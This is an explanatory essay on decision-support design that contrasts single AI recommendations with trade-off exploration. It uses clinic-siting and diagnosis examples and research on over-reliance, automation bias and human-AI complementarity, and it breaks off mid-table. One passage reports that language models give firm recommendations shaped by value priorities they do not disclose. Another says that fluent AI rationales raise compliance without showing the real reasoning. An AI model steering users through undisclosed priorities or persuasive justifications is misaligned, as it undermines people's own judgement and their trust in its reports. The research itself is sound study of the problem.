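# Exploring trade-offs or accepting an AI recommendation: which better preserves human judgement

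## One recommendation or a set of trade-offs: the two designs

Decision-support software helps people make decisions such as which patients to call back after a scan, how much water to release from a reservoir, or where to put a new building. Some of these tools are plain calculators, while others run on machine learning or on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the user. A tool built around a *single recommendation* gives one answer, or a ranked top few, which the user accepts or rejects. A tool built for *trade-off exploration* shows several good options and what each gains and gives up, then leaves the user to choose without naming a best one.

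Advocates of exploring trade-offs argue that it keeps human judgement in the decision, whereas a recommendation tends to replace it. Whether they are right, and how much exploration reduces accuracy or adds time and effort, depends on the kind of decision and on what one means by judgement.

### One clinic, four sites

Suppose a council must build a clinic on one of four sites. Its planners have estimated each site's cost, in millions of euros, and the average patient's travel time, in minutes. Lower is better for both. The last three columns give a combined score, explained below.

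| Site | Cost | Travel time | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | **19** | 25 | 70 |
| B | 14 | 20 | 20 | **24** | 54 |
| C | 22 | 15 | 26.5 | 29.5 | **52** |
| D | 16 | 25 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 66 |

Site B is two million cheaper and five minutes closer than site D, so nobody who cares about cost and travel has a reason to prefer D. Sites A, B and C are each *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other option beats them on one objective without being worse on another. Together they make up the *Pareto front*. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tools for this kind of problem, gives essentially this definition.

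With trade-off exploration, the council sees A, B and C and what it costs to move between them. Going from A to B costs 4 million and saves ten minutes, or 0.4 million per minute saved. Going from B to C costs another 8 million and saves only five more minutes, or 1.6 million per minute. The members can then argue about whether the last five minutes are worth 8 million.

To produce a single recommendation, the software has to combine two numbers into one. The simplest way is to compute cost + w × time, where w is the value, in millions, of taking a minute off the average journey, and to pick the option with the lowest score. With w at 0.3 the software picks A, at 0.5 it picks B, and at 2 it picks C. The switches come at 0.4 and 1.6, exactly the prices per minute that the council would have seen on the other screen. But a council that reads only "build at B" cannot tell that somebody has valued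 a minute at between 0.4 and 1.6 million. *The Weights can be Harmful* (Chen and Li, 2022) describes the same choice of designs in software engineering. A search with one set of weights aims for one point on the Pareto front, while a Pareto search approximates the whole front and lets the stakeholders pick.

A weighted sum can also exclude good options, whatever the weight. Suppose a fifth site, E, costs 19 million and has an average journey of 19 minutes. It is Pareto-optimal, and it is the only site that suits a council that can spend at most 20 million and has promised to keep the average journey under 20 minutes. Yet E beats B only if w is above 5, and beats C only if w is below 0.75, so no value of w selects it. The guide *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) lists as one advantage of computing the front that every point on it can be reached, whatever the front's shape.

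More sophisticated rules still weight the objectives. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) covers several, and describes mathematical methods as consistent and impartial. One of these rules defines an ideal option with the best value on every objective (here 10 million and 15 minutes) and selects the real option nearest to it. For the original four sites, that is B. If travel is measured in hours instead of minutes, the same rule selects A, because differences in time become very small beside differences in cost. Putting both objectives on a common scale removes the dependence on units, but it still weights them, because it makes the full spread in cost count as much as the full spread in time.

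Users don't enter weights for competing values into a large language model, but its recommendations still imply them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred these weights from answers to 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, tagged for whether they served or violated the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once. In 24 cases, neither option won more than 70 per cent of the physicians. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases, although their written explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides. Four models gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians pooled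 together. The other eight fell within the range of individual physicians, and the exact percentages shift when different physicians redo the tags. Even so, a patient who consults one of these models is in effect consulting a single doctor with firm priorities, without being told what those priorities are.

Good average performance does not reveal the problem either. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tracked an expert index of blood-sugar control better than older ones did, but in places still weighted mild lows relative to mild highs differently than the index did.

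### Questions of fact and questions of priority

A biopsy can usually settle whether a spot on a scan is a tumour. An AI recommendation on that question is therefore right or wrong, and if the software is right more often than the doctor, the doctor has a strong reason to follow its recommendation. Offering a set of trade-offs would be odd here. Deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit is different, because no later test will show that the patient chose wrongly.

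Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, trace the distinction to medical decision analysis of the 1950s, which separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how much it matters to someone. They imagine a 14-year-old boy, short but with no known disorder, who might take growth hormone. His doctor may weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no gain in height. The boy may think even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the trouble, and whoever pays may disagree with both of them. A better prediction of his adult height would only partly reduce their disagreement.

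*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes a starker case, in which Hal and Sal have the same cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give either of them six more months, with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, but Sal wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months. The right treatment differs even though the medical facts are identical, so a system that uses only those facts cannot recommend the right treatment for both.

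A recommendation could take Sal's wishes into account. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) warns that fixed and covert value judgements in treatment software risk a return to paternalism, and calls for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals. Such a system would still give a single recommendation, but the patient would decide how much each goal counts. Muralidharan and colleagues think this approach is useful but insufficient, partly because a grandchild's birth is hard to enter as a parameter, and partly because the patient also needs to see why the treatment fits.

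Many decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of value, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. The probability that she has cancer, p, is a matter of fact. The *evidence threshold*, the level p must exceed for a recall to be worthwhile, depends on values. If missing a cancer is k times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). A k of 19 gives a threshold of 5 per cent, and a k of 4 gives 20 per cent. Software that outputs only "recall" has both an estimate of p and a choice of k built into its answer.

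Trade-off exploration suits questions of priority because people often don't know beforehand how much weight they give each goal. Osika and colleagues distinguish preferences that people state before the computer searches for options, during the search, and after it. They cite research suggesting that people work out many of their preferences as they choose. A council may not know how much it would pay for a minute until it learns that the last five minutes would cost 8 million.

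There are still good reasons to recommend a single option. Osika and colleagues note that five objectives can produce hundreds of options, and that even three or four can make the comparison overwhelming. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* also points to recurring jobs, such as scheduling a workshop. Once someone has studied the alternatives, there is often little point in computing the whole front every time and having a person pick from it. The people who chose the weighting then know what it is, which removes much of the objection to a recommendation.

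A user who explores trade-offs still depends on whoever chose what to show. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, an analysis of commercial AI in management, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep only the formal sign-off. The council's chart shows *average* travel time, so a member who worries about the most remote village will find nothing about it there.

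### What preserving judgement could mean

In research on people working with AI, *over-reliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these terms to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of misuse and disuse, and adds that over-reliance is typically unintentional. *Automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, can lead to over-reliance. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the software 85 per cent and the pair 83 per cent, the doctor has gained from the help, but there is no complementarity because the software does better alone.

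These terms apply only when there is a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. That definition does not apply to the clinic decision, because A, B and C are all defensible and a council that accepts B has not accepted incorrect advice. "Preserving judgement" therefore has to cover more than reliance. It can mean at least four things, each of which can be measured.

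One test of human judgement is whether people catch the machine's errors. The obvious measure is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, but it has to be reported with the share of right outputs they reject, or a user who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that records the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision. It counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first decision for wrong advice, which excludes people who were wrong from the start and agreed with a wrong machine.

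Another is choosing in line with one's own values. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, use value-congruence, a measure of how well a choice matches what the person cares about. They borrow it from the leaflets and tools that help patients decide about treatment. A recommendation can score well on this measure. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a physician who has known a patient for thirty years, says "trust me" and picks exactly the treatment that fits the patient's values. They still object, because the patient has had no part in the reasoning.

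A third is keeping the skill. Researchers can test this by taking the help away and seeing how well the person manages, but not if the study ends with the last assisted decision.

The last is responsibility, which includes both feeling that a decision is one's own and having to answer for it. People can report the feeling, but the law and their employer's rules determine whether they must answer for the decision. One can exist without the other. Park observes that managers remain responsible for decisions even when the vendor's undisclosed priorities shape what the system will recommend.

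A design can do well on one count and badly on another. If the planners' travel model contains a mistake, a council that explores the trade-offs carefully may choose according to its values and feel fully responsible, yet never notice that every travel time on the chart is wrong. A very accurate recommender may leave few errors to catch while its users slowly forget how to do the work.

### The designs in between

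Few products fit either design exactly. The table uses the clinic example to show the range from one to the other, ordered by how much of the conclusion the software leaves to the council.

| Design | What the council gets |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Build at B." |
| Recommendation with explanation | "Build at B: it saves ten minutes over A for 4 million." |
| Cognitive forcing | The council records its own choice, then sees "Build at B." |
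| Warning without advice | "The travel time for C assumes a bus route that may close." |
| Short list | "Consider A or B," in no order |
| Evidence without a verdict | The council proposes B and sees the points for and against it |
| Trade-off exploration | A, B and C on a chart, with controls for cost and travel time |

An explanation gives reasons for the AI's recommendation but doesn't change the recommendation. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls this approach "recommend and defend". *Cognitive forcing* covers any step that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer, such as making their own decision first or waiting. It doesn't change the answer either, so the hidden w is still in it.

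A warning directs attention and is meant to leave the conclusion open. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models software that reveals selected facts about a case without recommending a decision. How well this works depends on whether users take the facts at face value or also ask why the software selected them. A council that sees a warning about C but none about A or B may well read it as advice.

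Short lists fit questions of fact most naturally. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) sketches an interface that narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. Dropping the improbable diagnoses requires no judgement about priorities, unlike dropping C from the council's list. The doctor can also call up evidence for and against each diagnosis. Miller prefers this design to recommendations when the stakes are high and there is time to think.

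The tools Koon calls "pre-conclusive" are at the far end of the range. In these, a user might move a slider and watch a graph change. Cancer clinics have a version called Pareto navigation for choosing radiation plans. Small details can move a tool back towards the recommendation end. For example, if the council's chart opens with B already highlighted, it is a recommendation of B with an unusually full explanation.

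## What 106 experiments found about people deciding with AI

Most experiments on people deciding with AI use a single recommendation and a question with a right answer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 results in all.

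The meta-analysis included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. That rule allows a test for complementarity but excludes most trade-off exploration. A chart of clinic sites A, B and C, for example, can't be scored alone because it doesn't choose a site. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence on whether people improve a recommendation by making the final decision, but hardly any evidence on whether they would decide better with several options and no recommendation.

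### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). So an organisation that knew which was stronger would usually have got better results by using that one alone.

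The negative result is fairly robust, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single paper is left out. The 0.64 estimate is less certain, because statistical checks suggested that experiments in which AI helps people are more likely to be published.

Results also varied far more than chance would explain. Two divisions account for part of the variation.

| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
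|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to establish that human-AI pairs gain there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing has routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose the final answer.

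Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be negative. Trade-off exploration also divides the work, since the computer finds the options and the person weighs them. That makes it worth testing, but three experiments on other kinds of task can't show that it works.

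Much of the research in this period tried to improve recommendations by adding an explanation or showing how confident the AI was. Neither made a significant difference to how well the person and the AI performed together. This result comes from comparing experiments with and without each feature, often on quite different tasks, so an explanation may still help in a particular setting. But it gives little reason to expect that adding an explanation to a recommendation will make the person and the AI perform well together.

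### When overriding the AI pays

An example helps explain the split between experiments where the person did better alone and those where the AI did. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 scans show cancer. The AI is right on 85 and the doctor on 75, and the doctor is right on 9 of the 15 the AI gets wrong. Both are therefore right on 66, only the AI is right on 19, and both are wrong on 6.

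| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 66 | 9 | 75 |
| Doctor wrong | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If the doctor always knew which of the two to believe, the pair would get 94 scans right and miss only the six that both get wrong. A doctor who never overrides the AI gets 85. Anything in between depends on the overrides:

pair's score = 85 + good overrides − bad overrides

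The doctor and the AI disagree on 28 scans, and the AI is right on 19 of them. A doctor who overrides the AI at every disagreement scores 75, the same as without the AI, and one who settles each disagreement by coin toss averages 80. A doctor who overrides the AI on 6 of the 9 disagreements where it is wrong and 4 of the 19 where it is right scores 87, higher than either the doctor or the AI alone. If the doctor instead overrides it on 8 of those 19, the score drops to 83, because the doctor corrects the same number of AI errors but introduces four more.

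To beat the AI, then, the doctor must, when they disagree, be more than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. In general, the required ratio is 1 + d/r, where d is the AI's lead over the person and r is the number of cases the AI gets wrong and the person would get right, both per 100 cases. Doctors can work carefully and catch real mistakes and still fall short of this ratio.

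Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with AI 69 per cent. For every 100 reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they rightly overrode it. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with AI 90 per cent, well above either alone.

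The arithmetic is the same when the person is better than the AI and has to decide when to adopt its answer, so it can't by itself explain why pairs gained when people were better and lost when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The meta-analysis didn't test it, and stubbornness could produce some of the same pattern, because people who favour their own answers lose little when those answers are usually better.

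### Deciding which cases people should see

In almost all of these experiments, a person made the final decision on every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested what happens when the AI decides some cases alone. They recruited American adults online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, supplied the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements given an 80 per cent probability were true.

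In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. The researchers measured V(x), how often people were right when that probability was x. Following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.5, following the AI would be right 50 per cent of the time, while people were right 62 per cent of the time. At x = 0.81, following the AI would be right 81 per cent of the time, while people were right about 79 per cent of the time. People did better than the AI only when x was between about 0.33 and 0.69.

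Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic". Anyone who knows V and how often the AI produces each probability can predict, without a new experiment, how accurate any rule for dividing the cases will be. The prediction assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, not to its wording or to how the system chose what to reveal.

A second stage tested five rules on new participants. The times below are averages of human time over all statements, with those the AI decided alone counted as zero seconds.

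| Rule | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
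| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored about 73.3 per cent. Seeing its probability helped people a good deal but still left them slightly behind the AI. Both mixed rules beat the AI, so people did contribute something. They hardly needed assistance on the statements left to them, where seeing the AI's probability raised the overall score by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI's most useful information concerned the statements it was confident about, and people used that information poorly when they made those decisions themselves.

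Participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending roughly 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. This loss of effort, which resembles the start of automation bias, did only modest damage to the quality of their own information. Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that participants in the first stage rated as definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimated that removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's probability its proper weight would add only 0.1.

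Professionals may make different mistakes from amateurs. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Training people to doubt themselves might therefore help amateur fact-checkers but do little for radiologists.

This experiment is one of the few that compare designs directly, but all five rules concern the same true-or-false question. Its mixed rules save more than half the human time by removing people from most decisions. That is an advantage if the aim is to label statements correctly, but it would make little sense for the council choosing a clinic, where the decision depends on how much the members value a shorter journey.

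### When the AI is far ahead

A larger lead makes it harder for a person to improve on the AI. Suppose the AI in the scan example improves to 95 right out of 100, while the doctor stays at 75 and is right on 3 of the AI's 5 remaining errors. The doctor then has 3 possible useful overrides and 23 harmful ones. To improve on the AI, the doctor must be almost eight times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right, up from about twice.

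Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a better model would change their results. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assess 5,000 of the statements with web access, and combined its probabilities with the V they had measured in 2024.

| Predicted accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
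| Best mix of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a human make the final decision did not lower predicted accuracy with the older model, but lowers it by 3.4 points with the newer one, even though the people themselves do much better than before. The best mix still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but this adds almost no accuracy. These are predictions, and people who have grown used to better AI may now follow it more readily than the 2024 participants did. The newer model may also be more accurate than the table shows, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

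Some gaps in medicine are much wider. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which a simulated panel of experts decides what to ask a patient and which tests to order. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and the internet, and 22 per cent without them, according to iNews24's Korean report *"Better than a doctor"* (2026). On cases from emergency admissions data, the tool scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

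These figures compare the tool with doctors working without it. But the tool leads by 47 points, 83 to 36. Even if the physicians could correct 10 of the tool's 17 errors in every 100 cases, they would have to be 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong diagnosis as a right one. General physicians facing a rare disease are unlikely to manage that.

It is less clear how far the same gap exists in hospitals. iNews24 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. A similar caution applies to an earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model in that study matched and often outperformed doctors, partly on real emergency cases. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance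 of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out that the emergency task was to suggest diagnoses as a blinded second opinion, not to manage patients or make decisions in real time. Before removing a doctor's final say, a hospital would need to know how large the gap is for its own patients and doctors.

Some researchers want to keep people in the decision even where the AI is better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people make good AI advice worse by trying to improve it, partly because they need to feel useful when they are responsible for the result. The article still rejects full automation, because that would give up any chance of people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. This is a reason to look for better ways of working together, but it doesn't justify keeping an arrangement that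 already does worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues make a stronger argument, that some errors are much worse than others. In the example of the AI that is right on 95 scans, a doctor who makes 2 good overrides and 5 bad ones lowers the score to 92. Suppose both good overrides caught cancers the AI had missed, all five bad ones led to needless recalls, and missing a cancer does 19 times as much harm as a needless recall. The doctor has then prevented 38 units of harm and caused 5, so the final say was worth having despite the lower score. But if two of the five bad overrides dismissed real cancers, the harm caused rises to 41 and the doctor has made things worse. A hospital that defends the doctor's final say on these grounds should therefore record which errors its doctors correct and which they introduce.

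A very accurate AI also leaves some priorities for people to decide, such as how much to spend on an additional correct diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, reported that one configuration was right in 79.9 per cent of cases at $2,397 a case, and another in 85.5 per cent at $7,184. The second costs about $85,000 more for each additional correct diagnosis, and a hospital could sensibly ask to see both configurations before choosing one.

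An AI system can recommend the right answer and still be poor at supplying alternatives. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test of 21 language models on 29 standardised cases. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider. A doctor who wanted to compare possible diagnoses would therefore have had a poor list to work from.

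## Why people accept wrong recommendations

People improve on an AI's recommendations only if most of the ones they override are wrong. In many experiments, people instead accept wrong recommendations and make mistakes they would not have made alone. How often this happens depends partly on how the software presents its recommendation.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

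Each participant used some of these designs:

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with the carbohydrate saved and the flavour match |
| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Update | The suggestion and explanation after giving an answer, with a chance to change it |
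| Wait | The suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

The last three are cognitive forcing designs. The results below combine these three into one group and the two explanation designs into another, because the designs within each group did not differ significantly. The results cover the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
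| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, people working without it were right about half the time, while people who saw its suggestion with an explanation were almost never right. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of that lost accuracy. It helped less with the full decision, in which people also had to choose the best replacement. Over-reliance on that decision fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be due to chance.

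Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions, so the table implies that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the explanation designs and about 67 per cent with the forcing designs. Forcing seems to have made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, including good ones.

The paper concludes that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and attributes this to the extra mental effort. But the difference in liking was small and could be due to chance. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants averaged 3.78 out of 5 for the explanation designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs. They rated the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who liked and trusted their system more also did worse when the AI was wrong,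 but that could be because people who trust an AI follow it more.

The averages hide a difference between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the midpoint. Forcing cut over-reliance on the ingredient from 77 to 57 per cent in the high group. In the low group, the fall from 50 to 37 per cent could be due to chance. Only the high group improved on the full decision, and only that group liked the forcing designs significantly less. A company that followed its users' preferences might therefore remove the forcing step for the people it helps most. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* relays a similar warning that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much their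 decisions would benefit.

### Saving effort

Checking a recommendation sometimes takes as long as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or studying the explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either.

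Checking an AI recommendation is worthwhile when e × L is greater than c, where e is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the harm from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of a check that would catch the error. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and a mistake wastes an hour of work, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes.

An explanation can encourage checking by lowering c, but only if it is easier to examine than the original problem. Raising L should also help. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites evidence that people are less likely to over-rely when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort it takes. A study participant earning a few cents per question may therefore accept advice that they would check at work.

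### A system that is usually right

Better AI lowers e, so people have less reason to check. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, and found that recruiters were less careful when the AI was better. Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a researcher, concludes that people and AI working together may not improve as fast as the AI does.

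A more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions if people trust it too much to catch its errors. Suppose an AI misjudges ten of 100 job applications and recruiters catch six of those errors, leaving four. An improved version misjudges only five, but recruiters now trust it and catch none, so all five errors remain.

Employers can pay people to stay alert, but the price rises as errors become rarer. A reviewer makes 10 checks for each error found when one case in 10 is wrong, and 200 when one in 200 is wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reach a similar conclusion in their work on how organisations motivate human overseers. They find that getting people to oversee AI effectively becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

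When an AI's errors are rare and do little harm, a recruiter can reasonably stop looking for them to save time. This becomes a problem when the recruiter saves the effort but the rejected applicant bears the harm.

### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a recommendation without helping them check it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals for a global health challenge and randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

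Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could compare with the facts in the application. On subjective criteria, which depended on personal judgement and gave evaluators less to check the rationale against, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it included one.

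The rationale also did not show how the AI had reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces the recommendation and the rationale in the same way, by generating likely text. The rationale is a plausible case for the recommendation, and it can be just as fluent when the recommendation is bad.

It is less clear whether the rationales made decisions worse. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than with none, and that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. A later account by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, also reports greater compliance but is more negative about quality. It says that bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to the verdicts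 of four experts, and that adding rationales removed the gain, largely because evaluators rejected more proposals the experts would have advanced. The experts' verdicts are only a benchmark, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

Evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale. They may have been checking the AI, which would be encouraging, or they may have already disagreed with it and been looking for support.

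### Several AIs that agree

A cautious user might ask several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested the effect of doing so with 348 online participants. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right on 70 per cent of the test cases.

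Participants answered more accurately with three advisers than with one, but five did not improve accuracy further. When the advisers largely agreed, participants tended to over-rely on them. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused participants and made them worse at judging which advice to follow.

Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 34.3 per cent of cases and all three wrong in 2.7 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, a unanimous answer is therefore right about 93 per cent of the time. But if the advisers always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one adviser's answer. Tsuchiya and Baba drew their advisers from models trained on the same pool of 500 cases,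 so the errors probably overlapped somewhat. Users cannot tell from three matching answers alone how much independent evidence they have.

### Expertise

Experts can fall into the same habits as everyone else, even though they should find errors more easily. In the proposal-screening experiment, the effects were similar for the 72 evaluators classed as experts and the 156 others. This is modest evidence, because the researchers counted any MIT Solve employee, sponsor or reviewer as an expert, and some of them may have known little about health.

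In medicine, automation bias could lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not help them detect the AI's wrong recommendations. Yet the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI too little weight. Training may help doctors spot errors but also make them confident enough to reject good advice.

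Most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novices. These results are a reason to test for over-reliance in hospitals, but they can't show how common it is there.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Okoone reports that evaluators in the screening experiment agreed with the AI's recommendations about 75 per cent of the time when they saw them. Much of this agreement would have occurred without any reliance on the AI, since evaluators who saw no recommendation reached the same verdict as the AI 54 per cent of the time.

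Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before and after the advice. They count only cases in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, was right at first, and calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
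- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The earlier example of 100 scans shows why both rates matter. The doctor and the AI agree on 72, only the AI is right on 19, and only the doctor is right on 9. We can compare two doctors who start from this position and each switch to the AI's answer on 18 scans.

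| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right | 15 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
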